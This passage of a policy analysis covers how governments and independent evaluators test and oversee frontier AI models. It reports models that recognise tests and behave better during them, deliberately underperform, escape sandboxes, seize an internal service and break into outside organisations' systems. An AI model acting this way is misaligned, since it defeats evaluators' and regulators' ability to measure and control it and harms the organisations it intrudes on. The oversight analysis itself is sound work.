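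Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might also have lowered the chance.

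The range is so wide because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than three times the size of this trial, which took about 22,600 hours of participants' time.

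A company with these results could truthfully tell a regulator that its models made no significant difference, or that they helped beginners at nearly every step. An official would need the full study to understand how little either statement settles. The results are also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, because two new models came out during the eight weeks and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

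Written tests take hours instead of months, but they can mislead in the other direction because experts write the questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to spot a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which no written virology test would have predicted. In the pathogen example, the regulator would still have to rely on quick tests during the first month, because employees would keep using the model while it waited for a longer trial. A laboratory trial would be more useful later, in deciding whether to keep the restrictions.

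### What each kind of access can settle

Testers can do very different things depending on what the company gives them.

| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How well the released safeguards resist a customer or an attacker | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when it complies | Whether the safeguards work, and whether the model is holding back |
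| Internal reasoning | Whether the model suspected a test or considered cheating | Anything the model didn't write down |
| Weights | What the model can do after fine-tuning, including by a thief | How the company uses the model |
| Company records | Who used the model, which tests the company skipped, how staff handled alerts | Anything nobody recorded |
| Staff | Why people made their decisions, and where else to look | Whether their accounts are accurate |

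Companies often argue that safeguards make a model with a dangerous ability safe to release. Checking that argument takes two versions of the model. The tester uses the one without safeguards to find out how dangerous the ability is, then tries to get the same help from the one customers will use. With only the public interface, a tester who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model could have given the answer without its safeguards.

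Access to the model's reasoning matters more than it used to because models can recognise tests and may behave better during them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Companies often show customers only a summary of the reasoning or none at all, so outside testers have to ask for the original.

Model weights are the most sensitive item, but testers rarely need their own copy. The company can let them fine-tune the model on the company's machines and observe the results. This is the best check on a model that deliberately does badly in tests, since a little training on correct answers may bring out an ability the tests had missed.

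Someone with complete control of the weights would still need records and interviews to learn how many employees use the model or whether it can start training runs by itself. The company can limit access to those too, as OpenAI did when it kept its own response to the Hugging Face breach outside the investigators' scope. For the pathogen example, a regulator should first ask for the version without safeguards and the usage logs. Access to the weights could wait unless the testers suspected the model was deliberately underperforming.

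### Testing agreements and the EU's power to evaluate

In the United States, CAISSI, the centre at the standards agency NIST that was called CAISI until recently, is responsible for testing frontier models for the government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems and says it will work through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These agreements also cover post-release assessments and security research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

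Britain's institute works in much the same way. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both the US and British bodies, including joint work to test Microsoft's models and assess their safeguards. Only the EU's AI Office has a legal right to test models.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
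| Must the company cooperate? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026, for models the AI Act covers |
| When does testing happen? | Before or after release, when the company provides the model | Before or after release, when the company provides the model | When the AI Office demands access; the Act requires no official test before release |
| Does it reach internal models? | Only if the company offers them | Only if the company offers them | Doubtful for models the company never means to sell |

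Article 92 of the AI Act sets out the European power, which works in stages.

1. The AI Office normally begins by requesting documents and information. The Commission has already sent its first requests of this kind.
2. It can then evaluate the model itself if the information isn't enough to judge whether the provider is complying. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel of independent scientists. It has to consult a board of member-state representatives first.
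3. It may discuss the provider's own tests and safeguards with the provider before demanding access.
4. The demand must give reasons and a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. The AI Office can ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act doesn't name weights or versions without safeguards, but that phrase seems broad enough for both.
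5. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.

This power is useful for investigating a model that officials already have doubts about. It is less suited to identifying which models need investigation, because the AI Office doesn't have to test every frontier model, and a provider may release one without waiting for the Office. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks around the time of release, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. A tester who starts with that report will usually be testing a model that the public can already use.

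The main advantage of the voluntary agreements is that they can give testers earlier access. A company that trusts the testers may hand over a model weeks before release, and in a form that its lawyers would resist giving to a regulator. But the company's launch plans determine how long the testers get. The Code of Practice suggests that at least 20 working days is adequate for most evaluations, while the sessions in the biology trial took 39.

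"Pre-deployment" testing also usually means testing before public release, and a company may use a model internally for months before that. Companies have sometimes voluntarily given outside evaluators access to study this internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies during a fixed four-week window. That is closer to an inspection of internal deployment than anything a US, UK or EU government agency can demand, but any of the four companies could decline to take part next time.

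### What a published risk report left out

Anthropic publishes far more about its models' risks than the states require, so its reports are a favourable case for relying on paperwork. Its 186-page report from August 2026 covers its models as of 15 July, including one that only employees could use and that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. In the section on misalignment, the risk of a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, Anthropic based its argument on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low.

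Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

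The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who carefully read all 186 public pages would therefore have reached the right conclusion on overall risk, as far as METR could tell, but would have trusted one of the main safeguards too much.

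The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm gives no assurance about its successor, whereas good safeguards might carry over. A state official who noted only "low risk" from a quarterly summary would not know that a rating based on limited ability no longer applies once the next model arrives.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The evidence included a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because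 of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

For the August report, METR had much deeper access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

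The conclusions alone look like three endorsements. The reviewers' disagreements were about the monitoring, the survey and the threshold. A regulator would need to follow these over time, but California's quarterly summaries could omit all of them.

METR could find these faults in Anthropic's paperwork because the company let it read so much, so the faults don't show that the paperwork is worse than competitors'. Outsiders have less to criticise when a developer shares less, which puts more open companies at a disadvantage. States could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to send the regulator its full internal assessment and a list of anything removed from the public version. The regulator would also need staff who could understand the assessment.

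### Staff and budgets

Few public bodies have the staff to test AI models, and those that do lack legal powers. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, enough to design its own experiments and run several at once, but it has no legal right of access to any model.

The AI Office has the legal right to access models, but only some of its staff could test a frontier model. It had more than 125 employees in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators, and it also has to promote AI in Europe and oversee much of the rest of the AI Act. Its power to bring in outside experts may therefore turn out to be the most important part of Article 92.

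In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISSI's predecessor. Going by Josh You's estimate, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. CAISSI's duties have grown since 2024 and its budget may have too, but only a very large increase would change the comparison. A government tester does have an advantage over private evaluators in its access to classified knowledge about weapons, which they can't buy. Without that knowledge, a private evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct.

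The two state offices receive more paperwork than CAISSI but have less capacity to test the claims in it. Under SB 53, Cal OES receives documents but no models to evaluate. New York's DIGIT office made its first full-time hire only in September, but it has the better chance of building a technical team because the large developers pay its costs. To do so, it will have to persuade people to work for a state salary when the companies it supervises pay several times as much.

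Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify the claims, and conclude that the state will have to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. At present the state can do very little of that verification. California, New York and Illinois would be examining the same handful of companies, so it would make little sense for each to hire its own virologists and security researchers. They could pay for one shared team, or contract with CAISSI or a national laboratory, and keep a few people in each office who know enough to ask for the right test and understand the results.

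In the pathogen example, California would need perhaps two biologists and an engineer within days, for a month. An agency can't recruit that fast, so it would have to sign the contract, complete the background checks and agree on the rules for handling secrets before anything went wrong.

### Outside auditors

Most proposals fill the gap with private auditors. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires independent audits. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers hire an auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted material and let the attorney general see the full report. SB 53 left audits out.

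Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice agree to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Because so few evaluators are available, use of the second exception could become common. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies in the United States that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

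That announcement also introduced the deepest arrangement so far. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the terms:

- METR's team gets company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.
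- METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.
- METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

These terms are much better than those METR had for its October review, when Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether. They also cover company records and staff, which no government testing agreement is known to guarantee.

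Payment is the usual weak point of private auditing, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has traditionally been funded by donations and refused payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consultancy that has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic's money, but its business helping companies adopt Claude gives it a reason to soften criticism of Claude.

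The EU's Digital Services Act has more developed rules for another industry. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, can't do the job for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. An AI law could copy all three conditions nearly word for word. The first would rule out some of the best-qualified evaluators, since many have done paid testing for the companies they would audit, so it might need a few years to take effect.

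A company can influence an audit by limiting its scope, as well as through money. A developer that lets auditors examine its published framework but not its internal models will probably get a clean report. The regulator should therefore set a minimum scope that includes internal deployment, and let auditors go beyond it when they find something odd. GovAI goes further for serious incidents and near misses, recommending compulsory independent investigations and rules on which data a developer must preserve, so that investigators can still examine the logs.

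A more basic difficulty is that an audit needs a standard. Accountants, for example, have detailed rules for what counts as revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anything similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, that nobody has a settled way of measuring whether a model would resist human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the existing tests. She thinks outsiders should put less effort into checking claims and more into producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for ways to test them.

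This seems right about loss of control but less so about other risks. An auditor needs no new science to check whether a company ran the biology tests it promised, who can copy the weights, and whether a filter was switched on. But such an audit shows only that the company followed its own framework. If the framework is poor, a clean audit could do harm by making it look sound. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, made a related point about METR's new position. She said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

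### Secrecy, delay and capture

Companies reasonably worry that each outsider who sees an unreleased model adds to the risk that its secrets will leak. Evaluators are attractive targets for hackers because they may hold sensitive material from several developers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and treated both incidents as near misses.

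Testers can avoid most of this objection by working on the company's premises. If they use company laptops and leave the weights where they are, a break-in at the evaluator's office reveals much less. Working on-site doesn't help with what the testers may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

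Anthropic's reason is respectable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at one company might help others do the same. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that even METR and Anthropic researchers found hard to interpret. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that competitors can learn safety methods they could hardly share in private, scientists outside the industry can form their own views, and everybody can judge whether the evaluators did a good job.

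The obvious way to resolve this conflict is to give the public the redacted report and a regulator the complete one, under the same confidentiality that already protects incident reports. Otherwise, only the company and the evaluators it admitted see all the evidence.

Delay is a serious objection if every model has to wait for outside tests. Eight weeks of laboratory work would be a long time for a company whose rivals release a new model every month or two, and it could tempt developers to keep models internal for longer, where fewer rules apply. But not every test has to block a release. A regulator could ask for quick tests of the most dangerous abilities before release and let slower work continue afterwards, with limits on access if the early results were bad. METR (2026) prefers regular assessments of a whole company to tests of a single model just before its release. Company-wide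 assessments would also cover models that never reach the public.

Having people on site makes assessments faster, because they already have laptops, permissions and contacts at the company and don't have to spend the first month getting them. METR published its review of the misalignment argument 97 days after the date that Anthropic's report covered. Its study of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October appeared on 5 November, five days after the month ended.

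However, familiarity can also make evaluators less independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, has too few people and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some such employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat living with or dating the people under audit as a conflict of interest.

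The people who write AI policy are a small, closely connected group. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi and colleagues' list of contributors. These moves aren't evidence of bad faith. Very few people can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them know each other, so a rule that excluded everyone with a friend at a laboratory would leave hardly anyone to do the work.

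METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it is not too close to the companies it evaluates. It told Anthropic in May that the company's evidence was inadequate, and in October that its report was far from ruling out misalignment. Rotating the people on site, disclosing personal ties and having a second evaluator repeat some of the tests would all help protect METR's independence, and none of these measures would be expensive.

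Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks, but those examiners have legal authority and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR's team is there at Anthropic's invitation, which could end after a change of management, a bad quarter or an embarrassing report, and METR would have no legal way to object. A law could keep the same six people in place but have a regulator appoint them, so that they would still be there after a report the company disliked.

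## Powers to investigate, penalise and stop

Evaluators who work by invitation can advise a company to delay a release but can't force it to. That requires legal powers, and five matter here: demanding documents, entering a company or testing its models, ordering a fix, imposing a fine, and halting training, use or release. Few authorities have all five. California can fine a developer but can't test its models. The EU can keep a model off the European market but may be unable to stop the developer's own staff from using it.

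The state entries below are based on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (General Business Law, Article 44-B), Illinois's Public Act 104-0538, and older laws that apply to any business.

| Power | EU | California | New York | Illinois | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes (AI Act, Article 91) | Scheduled filings; attorney general can subpoena more | Scheduled filings; attorney general can subpoena more | Scheduled filings; more if the attorney general sues | Yes, under consumer and defence-industry laws |
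| Enter or test | Can test (Article 92); no express right to search offices | No | No | No, but private audits are compulsory | Only by agreement |
| Order a fix | Yes (Article 93) | Only through a court | Only through a court | Only through a court, if at all | Only for unfair or deceptive practices |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, if the attorney general sues | Rarely for a first offence |
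| Halt training, use or release | Release, yes; training and internal use, doubtful | No specific power | Only for operating without registering | No specific power | No specific power |

### How the European powers work

The EU's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The legal text is on the European Commission's pages *Article 91* (documents), *Article 92* (testing), *Article 93* (corrective measures) and *Article 101* (fines).

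1. The Commission can request any information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. The request must give a purpose and a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model.
3. The Commission can ask the provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk that testing has turned up, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers its own commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
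4. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, giving bad information, refusing access or refusing a corrective measure. It must first send its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detail that considerably strengthens these powers. Access for testing can include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise, a developer could read the testers' questions and learn what they suspected.

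The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. None of the three state laws grants a comparable power.

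A provider might challenge an interim order by arguing that a procedural regulation can't create a power that isn't in the Act. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only settles how quickly it can do so. The regulation has been in force only since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the courts have had little chance to consider the question.

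The AI Office's first tool is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough. This makes sense for an office with few specialists. Pisonero Hernández, reporting for Agence Europe before the powers took effect, wrote that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. A separate European testing centre should help, but the Commission doesn't expect it to operate until 2027.

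### Whether the Act reaches a laboratory

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which matter because document requests work best when someone has told the office what to ask for.

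The AI Office then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face breach and a separate case in which an Anthropic model under test got into the systems of three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

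*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Nobody has yet found that either company broke the Act.

The companies' best defence is the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *Article 2*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but that exemption is less useful to a commercial laboratory.

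An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission's position is sensible policy but a rather weak reading of the text, because the exclusion ends when a company puts the model on the market, and a company hasn't done that if the model escapes. The virus comparison also supports a stronger rule than the Commission's. Governments regulate what happens inside laboratories that handle dangerous viruses because it would be too late to start after a virus escaped.

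A more promising argument, which Stanciuc attributes to Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Like the duty to report incidents, this argument should work best where a released model was involved, as in the Hugging Face breach.

The exemption matters more for stopping a model than for fining a company. The Commission can still collect a fine after three years of legal argument, but an order to stop using a dangerous model loses most of its value within the first few weeks of delay.

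### Fines in the states

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a prohibited false statement or break their own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is 3% of that, or $1.5 billion, which is about eleven days' revenue. The Californian maximum is $1 million, which the company earns in ten and a half minutes. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to reach the European figure. (The €15 million alternative in the EU matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.)

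Suppose this company could release a model a week earlier by skipping a safety test it had promised to run, and the extra week was worth $50 million. In California, it would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum of $1 million for that violation. In the EU, the maximum fine of $1.5 billion would outweigh the gain if the company thought it had more than about a 3% chance of paying it. Actual EU fines will usually be lower, since the Commission has to be proportionate and take account of commitments the provider has made, but they could be far below the maximum and still exceed California's.

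California considered a better formula, under which the maximum penalty would have grown with the size of the model. The vetoed SB 1047 would have set the maximum at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. At the rental prices used earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, a first violation could have cost up to $14 million, which is still small for the largest companies.

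The attorney general would also handle investigations. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to investigate, but LawAI notes that California's Department of Justice has general investigative powers it could use for AI incidents, including subpoenas for records and testimony. The attorney general needs a reason to open an investigation, though, and the best evidence is in the quarterly summaries of internal risk that Cal OES holds. LawAI reads SB 53 as giving Cal OES no authority to share those summaries, so the attorney general may never see them.

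LawAI proposes giving Cal OES its own powers to demand records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts, publish its findings, and make developers investigate specific questions. Developers would also have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. The proposal would fix the problem more reliably than a sharing clause, but Cal OES would need people who know what to ask.

New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which the same company would earn in about half an hour. The state's register looks more powerful, because a large developer can't lawfully operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. A general provision of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, so a developer that refused to register could face an order to stop. That ground wouldn't cover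 a developer that registered properly and then trained a dangerous model. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

In an extreme case, California's governor could try declaring a state of emergency, which brings the power to commandeer private property. The legal definition requires "extreme peril" to people or property and lists cyberterrorism as an example. It is unclear whether a model on a company's servers would qualify, and emergency powers would be an odd basis for AI policy.

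### A moral obligation in Washington

In September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI and signed an accord on super intelligence with the heads of AI companies. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind a private company only where a statute gives the president that authority, which is why Biden's order on compute reporting relied on the Defense Production Act. The accord has even less force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

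Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

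Its leaders have nevertheless warned companies, as Stan reports, that they won't tolerate late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility. They didn't name a penalty. If a company ignored the warning, the government would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

- **The Federal Trade Commission Act** is probably the most useful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic compulsory demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The FTC can also ask a court to block a practice before it happens. It would have to show that the practice was deceptive or likely to injure consumers substantially, which is easier for a chatbot on sale than for a model that only engineers use.
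- **The Defense Production Act** makes it a crime to wilfully refuse a demand for information, with a maximum fine of $10,000 or a year in prison, or both. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, and it provides for collecting information about AI companies much more clearly than for stopping them.
- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act**, the federal hacking law, might apply when an agent breaks into someone's computers. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a reasonable argument but would face hard questions about intent, since nobody at the company told the agent to do it. It wants Congress to cover developers that recklessly cause a break-in.
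- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018** lets agencies exclude a supplier whose products pose a security risk. The company can go on training models and selling them to everyone else.

The FTC could give the accord a little legal force. It has long treated a company's broken privacy promises as deception, and a developer that publicly pledged to use outside evaluators and then didn't might face the same charge. This indirect enforcement wouldn't work against a company that avoided making specific promises.

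The Department of War has already used the supply-chain law against a frontier developer, though not over a safety failure. In March 2026 it excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court later upheld the decision. LawAI objects that the court's broad reading of the word "manipulate" could make almost any deliberate design choice count as a supply-chain risk. If that reading stands, officials could threaten exclusion to make a company add or remove a safeguard.

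### Candour and punishment

In November 2026 the task force called for limits on liability for companies that report incidents. The events of the summer help explain why companies would want such limits. Since OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, it has received demands from the FTC and the AI Office, and a nonprofit has sued it under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Lawyers at another company who saw this could easily conclude that writing less down is safer.

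The choice of Emil Michael to build the federal reporting system is unhelpful because Anthropic would be reporting its mistakes to an official of the department that expelled it.

Aviation offers a precedent, and the details are less generous than people sometimes assume. A pilot who reports a violation to NASA's system can avoid a fine or a suspended licence only if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
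- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly;
- the pilot hasn't committed another violation in the past five years;
- the pilot filed the report within ten days.

That scheme mainly protects individuals. The Federal Aviation Administration's separate programme for companies is the closer model for an AI developer. An airline can avoid a civil penalty if it discloses its own violation before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately, and carries out a lasting fix that the agency accepts.

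Such a programme would have encouraged OpenAI to report soon after 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. But OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations two days later, so it would probably have lost the protection unless it could show that it had fixed the problem first. That seems like the right result, because the company would have had reason to report the problem and to keep the tests off until it had fixed it.

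The obvious objection is that protection shields negligence, because a developer could contain its agents badly, report every escape within hours and never pay for the damage. This objection is strongest against a broad limit on liability that also blocks victims' claims. Hugging Face did nothing to cause the breach, and it is hard to see why its ability to recover its losses should depend on how quickly OpenAI told the government. Blocking those claims would also remove one of the few financial reasons to build better containment.

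A narrower rule would bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence for a penalty, but they could still prove negligence from logs and interviews, and victims could still sue. A company would lose its protection if it repeated the failure without fixing the cause. LawAI suggests a softer version for Europe, in which the AI Office would treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring them. The Code of Practice already provides that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

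None of this helps if a company avoids learning about incidents, so LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 would require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

Protecting companies that report incidents also does little unless hiding one carries a large penalty. In California, a company faces at most $1 million for hiding an incident and possibly a large lawsuit for reporting it, so it has a financial incentive to stay silent. Legislators who want companies to report incidents should raise the penalty for concealment well above the penalty for the incident itself.

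### Powers needed before anyone is hurt

Fines are the least urgent power for a regulator of catastrophic risk. They can deter a company beforehand, but a company that has caused a pandemic won't have enough money to cover the damage. The other four powers are more useful early on, and the pathogen example shows roughly when the regulator would need them. In the first week, it needs to see the finding and the list of employees with access. In the second, it needs testers who can use the model. If they confirm the finding, the regulator needs to be able to order the company to restrict access. If the company refuses or can't do so safely, the regulator needs to be able to halt the model's use and any training run that builds on it.

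The model in the example is in California, and only employees use it. If someone told the attorney general about the finding, he or she could subpoena the records, but subpoenas can take weeks when a company contests them. The FTC would struggle to identify an injured consumer. The Commission has the strongest formal powers, but would first have to overcome the research exemption. It could more plausibly warn the company that it would block a European release, which might persuade a company that planned one. China's internet regulator can also keep a service from the public, but its filing rules don't cover purely internal use either.

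Nobody in Europe or the United States clearly has the power to order that company to stop using or training the model. The US president or a state governor might find such a power in emergency law, but they would be improvising during the emergency.

A power to halt research would have a precedent in drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration can place a clinical hold on a drug trial, which stops it from starting or continuing, if the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk. The rule is meant to apply before a drug reaches the market. The agency can impose a hold by telephone and explain its reasons in writing afterwards. Once the company has answered all the agency's concerns, the agency has 30 days to respond.

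Giving a government the same power over AI is risky because an official who can halt a training run can threaten to halt one for reasons unrelated to safety. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War makes that worry hard to dismiss. The power would need published grounds, such as a model's confirmed ability to help novices make a pathogen, and any halt should expire after a few weeks unless a judge extends it. An agency that doesn't buy the company's products should hold the power.

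## Whether light reporting schemes are strengthened later

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut down dangerous models. The governor vetoed it, and a year later the state settled for SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. People who accept a light law like this often expect to strengthen it later. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, called SB 53 "a small step" that gives policymakers a foundation. On this view, an office that starts by receiving reports will hire staff and get to know the companies, and a later law can reuse the first law's definitions and reporting channels.

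The opposite worry is that a light law hinders a better one. Other states copy its definitions before anyone has tested them, companies build their compliance around them, and politicians can answer demands for more by saying they have already acted. Two older American schemes, one for industrial chemicals and one for dangerous pathogens, both started light but turned out very differently.

### Forty years of a chemical list

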